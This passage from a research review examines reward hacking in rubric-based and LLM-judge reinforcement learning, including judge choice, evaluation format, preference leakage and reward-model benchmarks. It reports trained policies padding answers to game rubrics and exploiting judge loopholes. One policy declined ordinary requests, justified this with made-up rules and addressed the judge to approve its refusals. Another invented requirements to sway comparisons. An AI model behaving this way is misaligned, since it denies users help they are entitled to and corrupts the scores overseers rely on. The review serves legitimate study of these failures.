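These judges had no rubric, but they did have instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness also ran from 7 for no errors to 1 for five or more, so a longer answer scores lower even if each claim in it is just as reliable. That may have happened here. As the policy learned to include more of what the rubrics listed, its answers contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44 within prompts) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of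 incorrect claims (−0.01). Readers still see more false statements, so the decline matters, but judges with more neutral instructions might have reported a smaller one.

The reversal is milder on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy wins 68% of decided prompts with the rubric and 43% without it. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and other faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. But the balance of the rubrics can't explain why judges who never saw one were also less critical. Length is a more likely reason, since the policy's answers to these prompts were only 1.7 times as long as the base model's.

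All four runs showed the reversal. With GPT-5.4 as the only judge, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric checker and by 0.95 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B did best, but it won only 37.6% of its comparisons. The researchers trained each policy once, so some of the difference between runs is due to chance.

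### Held-out criteria and blind preferences

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine, using different models and three training runs per setting. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. They call the two scores rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage, which uses criteria specific to each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, which uses criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

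The full text of one test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Coverage and appropriateness are both rubric scores from the same judge, so the feedback format can't explain why coverage rose and appropriateness fell. Their criteria differ, so a second rubric can also expose a reversal, provided its writers had different priorities. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

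Next, two judges compared the trained policy's answers with the base model's, without a rubric and in both orders. The table gives the trained policy's win rate, calculated from the published counts, with half a win for each pair that had no consistent winner:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39.2 | 14.5 |
| Science | 93.2 | 27.3 |
| Dialogue | 65.5 | 53.1 |
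| Writing | 98.7 | 93.7 |

The paper leaves out the undecided pairs, which makes the medical result look more lopsided. The base model wins 65.7% of the remaining pairs according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 93.6% according to GPT-5.6-luna. Medicine is the only domain where both judges preferred the base model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference there varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

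In science, the two judges reached opposite verdicts, and either verdict alone would have seemed conclusive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have rewarded completeness despite the padding. When it checked the same answers for redundancy as a separate criterion, at most 1% of the trained policy's winning answers passed, compared with 35–42% of the base model's.

### Incomplete rubrics or a weighted sum

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the content of the rubrics. In the set they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. During training, the share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

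The base model's scores also fit this account. Its rubric score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 when the researchers put the medical rubric in its instructions, so it could already produce most of what the rubrics reward. Training may therefore have taught it more about what medical rubrics usually contain than about medicine.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead, because it lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. If pᵢ is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, the expected reward rises by wᵢ / Σ wᵢ per unit increase in pᵢ, regardless of which other criteria the answer meets. A reminder to drink water therefore adds as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care with the same weight, and the reminder is much easier to learn.

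The researchers checked this before any training by editing the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase with the same meaning.

Their alternative sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent, raising pᵢ is then worth

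(group's share of the total weight) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

Suppose a group contains three criteria that each carry a tenth of the total weight. Under the plain sum, meeting any one of them is worth 0.1. Under grouping, it is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 on average if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003 if it meets each 10% of the time. The policy therefore gains almost nothing from meeting one easy criterion in a group it otherwise fails.

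The researchers retrained the policy with this and several other changes:

| Medical training run, Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
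| Rewritten groups, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. In the editing test with grouped criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8 points. This hints that grouping helped by removing the reward for padding, and much less by penalizing a missed decision more heavily.

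All-or-nothing credit isn't essential either, since the "one overall score" run recovered slightly more with the same criteria. That run used implicit aggregation, which means the grader gave a single rating with the whole rubric in view.

The same table supports the incomplete-rubric explanation. Adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points with the weighted sum still in use, nearly as much as grouping did. Together with rewritten groups, it recovered about 60% of the loss. The added criterion closely resembles the physician criteria used for evaluation, so some of its effect comes from training the policy on what the evaluation measures. Even so, the two explanations look complementary.

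There is also direct evidence that adding the missing criteria would not be enough. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for chat prompts and tracked groups of criteria separately. Some criteria rewarded readability and conciseness, but scores on these fell steadily while the total rubric score rose. The policy lost points on these criteria because it could gain more on others, which a weighted sum allows however complete the rubric is.

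### What the controls rule out

Length alone can't explain the differences between the trained policies. Halving the length limit cut answers by 42% but left appropriateness almost unchanged, and the grouped run did better with much longer answers. Length is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop from the base model, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the base model's. The run with the strong KL penalty is the only weighted-sum run in the table with answers close to the base model's in length, and its appropriateness was close too. But that policy had learned little, keeping less than a third of the gain in coverage. The weak penalty lost most of the coverage gain and restored almost no appropriateness.

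The choice of judge affects the size of the drop but not its direction. GPT-5.6-luna scored the base model's appropriateness at 33.7 and the trained policy's at 14.4. A judge from the same family as the training judge scored them at 78.0 and 69.8, a much smaller decline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, agreed with physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's agreement measure).

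Another comparison separates the effect of the rubrics from the effect of how training used them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Training on these answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 and the HealthBench coverage score to 35.1. This is consistent with selection leaving less room than reinforcement learning to raise one score at the expense of the other, although a stronger model may have written the answers.

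### Where the gains survive

The clearest success is in writing, where both blind judges preferred the policy trained on writing rubrics in almost every comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored all four domains on the same four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids redundant material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. On these criteria, writing improved by 16.0 points, while medicine fell by 28.9, science by 11.2 and dialogue by 7.1.

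Dialogue was a more qualified success. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly preferred the trained policy and GPT-5.6-luna slightly preferred it. The policy also improved on Arena-Hard v2.0, where a judge compares answers without the training rubric. But it lost 7.1 points on the general criteria, mostly from redundancy. The judges apparently marked answers down for redundancy when asked about it directly, but not when judging the answer as a whole.

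Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report gains of 1.4 to 19.5 points on Arena-Hard for four base models in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. All four also improved on two writing benchmarks. The training judge was a Qwen model and the benchmark judge was GPT-4.1, so the policies had not trained on the evaluator's preferences. The reward combined a rubric score, an overall rating from 0 to 10, and the results of small programs that checked explicit requirements such as word counts. The weight of the overall rating fell gradually to zero over 800 steps.

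Because of that mixture, the Arena-Hard gains do not come from rubric training alone. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on the rubric score improved from 50.4 to 57.9 on WritingBench, close to the 59.3 achieved with the full reward. But WritingBench also scores answers against criteria for each prompt, so it is not a held-out format for that policy.

Weng and colleagues also ran a blinded check in which several LLM judges and three non-expert annotators compared answers, with the order swapped for the LLM judges. This is the right kind of test, but they describe it as a small sanity check and not a statistically powered study, so the main evidence for their method is the benchmark results.

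Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got less encouraging results. Their rubric training improved the scores it was aimed at, including a rise from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, but did little or nothing for Arena-Hard. Four of the papers started from Qwen3-4B:

| Study | Training reward | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after |
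|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Dialogue rubrics | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| Xia and colleagues | Chat rubrics | 61.8 | 70.8 at best, 67.4 late in training |
| Weng and colleagues | Rubrics, overall rating and programs | 14.7 | 22.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction-following rubrics | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Health rubrics | 10.3 | 10.6 |

The starting scores range from 10 to 62 for nominally the same model, so the papers' evaluation setups must differ greatly, and only changes within a row are meaningful. Training on conversational prompts produced gains that carried over to comparisons, but training on narrower tasks did not. In the study by Xia and colleagues, the gain shrank from 9.0 points at its peak to 5.7 late in training, while the rubric score kept rising.

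A policy can also get worse without its comparison score falling. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave their training judge known biases. One policy received a bonus for praising its own answers, and its score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard it scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the base model. The researchers suspect that the comparison judge rewarded the same tricks. The score may also have held steady because a score of 10 leaves little room to fall.

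It is only partly clear why medicine differs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures how much a policy can earn by merely naming things. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as much as adding real but unrequested content, compared with 13% in dialogue and about zero in writing and science. This fits medicine's large loss. Science rubrics still rewarded extra material, which would explain the smaller loss there.

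The writing results fit this pattern less well. The writing rubrics also rewarded unrequested content, and adding such content made the base model's answers more redundant in every domain, yet the trained writing policy improved. The researchers leave the reason open. One plausible reason is that in a writing task the text is what the user wants, so a fuller treatment is often better, whereas the parent of a feverish baby needs to know quickly whether to go to hospital. The number of criteria also differs between domains, with about 7.5 per prompt in science and around 30 in the other three, so results from these four domains can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

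### Remedies judged by held-out evaluation

A better training judge helps, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments the base model still came out ahead. To decide when to stop training without consulting the panel, they propose measuring how much less likely the policy is to produce its own rubric-guided answers once the rubric is removed from its instructions. In all four runs this gap tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations of at least 0.91. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, however, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model. The method can detect when a policy is exploiting its training judge's errors, but not when it is satisfying a flawed rubric.

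*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion is a reliable target. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. For an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. A stronger judge than the one used in training gave these scores. The policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak on ResearchQA, compared with 21.5 without dropout, and both benchmarks use rubrics.

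Xia and colleagues tested outside the rubric format, on Arena-Hard. Dropping half the criteria raised the late-training average from 67.4 to 69.5, and their own method raised it to 72.5. This method sorts criteria into broad dimensions such as factual reliability and communication style, standardises the scores on each dimension across the answers to a prompt, and averages them with equal weight, so a dimension with many criteria can't dominate one with few. The answers also became shorter, which suggests that the policy relied less on padding.

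The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph and adds a condition that makes an answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In blind medical comparisons with the base model, ProRubric raised the win rate from 39% to 61% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and from 15% to 30% with GPT-5.6-luna. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments favored the trained model over the base model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the groups.

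Xia and colleagues got the highest Arena-Hard score in these experiments, a late-training average of 79.6, by combining their rubric dimensions with a reward model trained on comparisons. They first removed the part of the reward model's signal that the rubric already captured. The reward model alone reached 77.1. Arena-Hard also uses comparisons, so for these two policies its format is closer to matched than held-out. Ratings, or criteria from outside the training rubrics, would be a fairer test of whether adding the reward model improved the answers.

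## Separating the effect of the format from the effect of the judge

When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric, the same panel reversed its verdict, so a change of judge can't explain the reversal. Few evaluations change the format while keeping the same judge. A developer who trains on a language model's ratings and then asks people to compare the answers has changed both the judge and the format, and either change could shrink the gain.

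### Four combinations of judge and format

An evaluation can use the judge that gave the training feedback or a different one, and the training format or a different one. This makes four cells. Bansal and colleagues filled all of them. For their comparison-trained policy, the gains in points of win rate are:

| Judge | By comparison (training format) | By rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (gave the training feedback) | 10.4 | 0.1 |
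| People | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the first comes from the experiment with RoBERTa reward models and the second from the main experiment. However, Bansal and colleagues say the main experiment shows the same pattern when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the evaluator.

An evaluator who saw only the 10.4 and the 4.3 might conclude that people are harder to impress than GPT-3.5-Turbo. The other two cells contradict this. Moving from comparisons to ratings lowers the gain by 10.3 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 6.9 with people, or 8.6 on average. Moving from GPT-3.5-Turbo to people raises the gain by 0.8 points in comparisons and by 4.2 in ratings, or 2.5 on average. Together the two averages account for the whole drop of 6.1 points. If the errors are independent, each average has a standard error of about 3 points, so the judge effect could easily be zero while the format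 effect probably is not. (The format effect includes any uniform shrinkage under ratings.)

Using a reward model complicates the scheme because the policy then trains against an imperfect copy of the judge. The judge's own scores can fall even when neither the judge nor the format changes, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

Two more studies help show which cells researchers usually fill. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on comparisons from simulated annotators. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against small judges that had learned from a larger one, gpt-oss-120b.

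| Study | Same judge, same format | Same judge, new format | New judge, same format | New judge, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | people | people |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | training judge with rubric | none | panel with rubric | panel without rubric |
| Dubois and colleagues | simulated annotators | none | people | none |
| Liu and colleagues, trained on ratings | gpt-oss-120b | none | none | GPT-4.1 |
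| Liu and colleagues, trained on comparisons | gpt-oss-120b | none | GPT-4.1 | none |

Only Bansal and colleagues asked the training judge for its verdict in another format. The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues also isolates the effect of format. The remaining rows change either the judge alone or both the judge and the format, so a smaller gain in those rows is not evidence of a format effect.

### A gain that disappears with a new judge

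AlpacaFarm shows how much a change of judge alone can affect results, because every judgement in it was a comparison. Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from different language models and prompts as a cheap substitute for human feedback. They flipped a quarter of the training choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. They then tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO and measured win rates against DaVinci-003 on 805 prompts.

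| Source of training feedback | Win rate from simulated annotators (%) | Win rate from people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.7 | 44 |
| Simulated annotators | 46.8 | 43 |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | not reported | 50 |
| People | not reported | 55 |

The policy trained on simulated feedback gained 10 points when simulated annotators judged it and nothing when people did. The crowd workers could see improvements, since the policy trained on human feedback scored 11 points higher than the starting model in their judgments. If Dubois and colleagues had asked people for ratings instead, the missing gain would have looked like a clear format effect.

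The simulator still predicted which training method works best, as its designers intended. The ranking of methods trained and tested in simulation correlated at 0.98 with the ranking of methods trained and tested with people. A judge can therefore rank methods well and still badly overstate the gain of a policy trained on its feedback.

Whether overoptimisation appeared also depended on the annotator. With human comparisons for both training and evaluation, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and the noisy simulated annotators reproduced this. With GPT-4 and a single prompt in both roles, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicts the human results. Checking agreement with humans would not have revealed the problem, because the single GPT-4 prompt and the pool of simulated annotators each agreed with the human majority 65% of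 the time.

A new GPT-4 judgement disagreed with the majority of earlier ones about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the simulated annotators used in training. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent feedback produces a worse reward model, which the policy then exploits. Their design changed the training annotator and the evaluator together, so the curves alone can't confirm this. But the human win rates in the table support it, because the policy trained on the more consistent GPT-4 feedback scored 7 points higher than the one trained on simulated feedback.

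### When the new judge is related to the old one

A change of judge is a weak test if the new judge has the same tastes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this with a crossed design much like the one for formats. Two teacher models each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and a copy of the same student model learned to imitate each set. Both teachers then judged the two students against each other. Write W(a, A) for the win rate that student a gets from its own teacher A, and m_a for its average win rate across both judges. With the same notation for student b and teacher B,

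leakage = ½ × [(W(a, A) − m_a) / m_a + (W(b, B) − m_b) / m_b]

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, both students average 50% and the leakage is 20%.

For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average over two benchmarks was 23.6%. It fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage (%) |
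|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) | 2.8 |

Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when those two models were the judges. This may mean that neither teacher favoured its own student, but it could also mean that the two judges have similar preferences, because the measure can't detect a preference they share.

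These students copied whole answers, while the policies in most alignment work learn from judgements. Li and colleagues also tested teachers that only compared pairs of answers. When students trained on those choices with DPO, leakage fell to 5.2%. This is reassuring, but reinforcement learning optimises harder than one round of DPO and could pass on more of a judge's preferences.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

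Judges can also favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference, and changing the format does not seem to remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and seven still did so when the researchers removed the ranking rubric. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about as much. Using a judge from a different family may not remove the bias either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer models that behave like them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's style and the data from its later training affect how strongly it favours itself.

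Some reported self-preference is only good judgement, because a strong model often does write the better answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two with the help of an independent standard. Let p be the share of prompts on which the judge's own answer really is better, u the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and v the rate when it is better. Then

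net bias = (1 − p) × u − p × (1 − v)

Suppose a judge's own answers should win on 80% of prompts. The judge gives itself the win on 90% of those prompts and on half of the prompts where it should lose. Its net bias is only 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A test can also show self-preference where there is none. Among the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own answers 1.09 points above other models' answers and a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounding factors.

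### Why some judges inflate gains more than others

Gains may be inflated because the policy has become too capable for its judge to assess reliably. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash quickly learned to exploit its judge, the weaker Flash Lite, on mathematics problems, and that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Adding a critic that argued against the policy's answers kept the judge accurate for longer.

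Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether judge hacking depends on the gap between policy and judge or only on the judge's quality. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on school mathematics. Judges from several model families graded each solution as correct or incorrect without seeing the reference answer, and a program checked whether the answer was actually correct. Because the format never changed, any inflation in the scores came from the judge.

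Judges often accepted more answers without a matching rise in accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 68% of the smaller policy's test answers to accepting 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Directly rewarding the larger policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the training recipe could work for that policy.

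Wang measured the depth of exploitation with

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and F the share it accepted later. An h of 1 means that the judge has come to accept every wrong answer. Judges that were better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones at the start had a lower h late in training (a correlation of −0.69). Size alone was a poor guide across families, as h was 0.37 for a Qwen judge, 0.67 for a Llama judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

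The gap was a worse predictor of how soon exploitation began. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge six times its size reached an h of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge five times its size took about 90, although the smaller gap should have made it faster. Twelve combinations are too few to rule out an effect of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the experiment hardly tests the situation in the debate study.

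Wang had a Llama judge score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges, and it caught many of them. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge (h at or below 0.05), while those that had fooled the two larger judges did so more often (h between 0.07 and 0.36). Other judges may be more likely to share a good judge's mistakes, which would make those mistakes harder to expose by switching judges.

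A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not show which of its flaws a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. They predicted which one a policy would exploit first from

exposure = N × p × a

where N is the number of answers per training step, p the share of the policy's answers that fit the pattern, and a the share of such answers that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and has a 60% acceptance rate earns about 6 rewards per step. One that makes up 0.3% and has a 90% acceptance rate earns about 0.7, so the policy should find the first pattern sooner even though the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

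In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure came first, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six. One judge was more accurate than another on normal answers (98% against 93%) but accepted more worthless answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. This doesn't contradict Wang, who used general-purpose judges and warns that the result may not hold for judges trained specially to check answers.

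All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and the GRPO formula explains why. If a judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. An accepted trick therefore changes the policy much more when honest attempts usually fail.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data, because only 19 of about 175,000 natural answers contained any of them. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The results are therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy exploits first than of how often exploitation occurs. If the same is true of formats, a judge's bias toward confident answers in comparisons is more dangerous than a bizarre flaw, because base models already produce confident answers all the time.

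### A policy that passes in a new format with a new judge

Experiments by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale show that a gain may not be real even if it survives a change of both judge and format.

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rate answers from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the ratings. Some of these small judges gave a rating immediately. The others, called reasoning judges, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

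Policies trained against non-reasoning judges mostly reached the maximum rating of 9 from their training judge, while gpt-oss-120b's ratings of them rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b solved the problem. The format and the source of the feedback stayed the same, so the collapse came from errors in how the training judges copied gpt-oss-120b.

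Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got high ratings from both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b. A standard accuracy test would not have predicted the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 0.88 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

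When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the smaller reasoning judge had largely stopped helping users. In the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently declined ordinary requests, justified this with made-up rules, and added text telling the judge that the refusal was correct. The judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and several attempts to strengthen the warning failed.

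Reasoning judges trained only with reinforcement learning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, led to the same collapse as non-reasoning judges. One possible explanation is that imitation also gave the small judges gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, so a trick that worked on them would work on gpt-oss-120b too.

The same policy did very well on Arena-Hard v2.0, which uses a different judge (GPT-4.1), comparisons instead of ratings, and different prompts. On creative writing it won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A new format exposes a trick only if the trick depends on the old format. Here both judges seem to have accepted claims made inside the answers, which is a weakness in either format. Policies built on two Qwen models did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the trick did not always carry over. Liu and colleagues warn against relying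 on a single judge or benchmark, but in this case only reading the answers revealed the trick.

They also trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy on comparisons, with each answer's share of wins in its group as the reward. On Arena-Hard, with the benchmark's adjustment for style, the two policies scored as follows:

| Training format | Size of reasoning judge | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
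| Ratings | 4 billion | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Comparisons | 8 billion | 90.8 | 86.2 |

The policy evaluated in its own training format led by 47 points on hard prompts, but its judge was also twice as large. A better judge could have produced a stronger policy, or one with more effective tricks, in any format. Liu and colleagues did train policies against an 8-billion-parameter rating judge, but they report no Arena-Hard result for them. They also don't report ratings of the comparison-trained policy, so half of the match effect can't be calculated. The near tie on creative writing adds little, because both policies scored close to the top of the scale.

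The comparison-trained policy's answers suggest that the format had some effect. They included invented requirements that they themselves met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the opposing answer for missing them. This can help the policy only when the judge sees both answers. To find out how much of the 47 points this explains, researchers would have to train both policies against judges of the same size, then have one judge both rate and compare their answers.

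## Choosing a reward-model benchmark whose format fits its use

In the experiments at Meta and Yale, two judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, yet the policies trained against them turned out very differently. Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score run the same risk, since models with similar scores may also produce very different policies. Most benchmarks test whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, but developers use the model to pick the best of many answers or to train a policy over thousands of steps.

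### What each benchmark format measures

The simplest measure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Other benchmarks put one correct answer among several wrong ones and measure how often the correct one gets the top score, so with four answers guessing gets 25%. In a best-of-n test, the reward model chooses from a pool of answers that one policy generated, and the score is the quality of the answers it chooses. Researchers can also train a policy with each reward model and compare the policies. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly do it to measure how well a benchmark that needs less predicts the outcome, which they report as a correlation.

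An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. A policy writes eight answers, A to H in order of quality, and two reward models score them:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward model X | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Reward model Y | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two reward models, X and Y, score eight answers labeled A to H from best to worst, which form 28 pairs. X orders A to G correctly but gives H the top score, so it gets the 7 pairs containing H wrong and has a pair accuracy of 75%. Y places A, G and H correctly but reverses the five answers in between, so it gets 10 pairs wrong and has a pair accuracy of 64%. In best-of-8 selection, X picks the worst answer despite its higher pair accuracy, while Y picks the best.

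A test that shows the correct answer, A, with three of the others chosen at random would favour Y. Y always picks A, while X picks it only when H is absent, which happens 4 times in 7. A test using pairs would also favour Y if every pair contained A, since X would get 6 of the 7 pairs right and Y would get all 7. The result therefore depends on which answers are compared as well as how many are shown together.

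X fails because it badly misjudges one answer. If its errors were ordinary noise, pair accuracy would be enough to predict best-of-n results. The earlier calculation for two formats would then apply to score and true quality: with a correlation of ρ between them, best-of-n selection achieves a share ρ of the gain from perfect selection. The same assumptions give

pair accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

A pair accuracy of 75% implies ρ = 0.71, and 65% implies ρ = 0.45. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made the same assumptions and compared the predicted curve with real reward models. Some models deviated substantially from the curve, and models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently as selection intensified.

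### Predicting best-of-n results

To measure how much accuracy does predict, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each one in turn played the part of the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies. They then calculated

share of possible gain = (true-reward gain from optimising the copy) / (true-reward gain from optimising the true reward itself)

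Pair accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two helped only slightly, raising the rank correlations from about 0.64 to at most 0.69. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, but a top answer with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards answers near the top. These reward models differed only in random label noise, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reward models with different training data or systematic biases.

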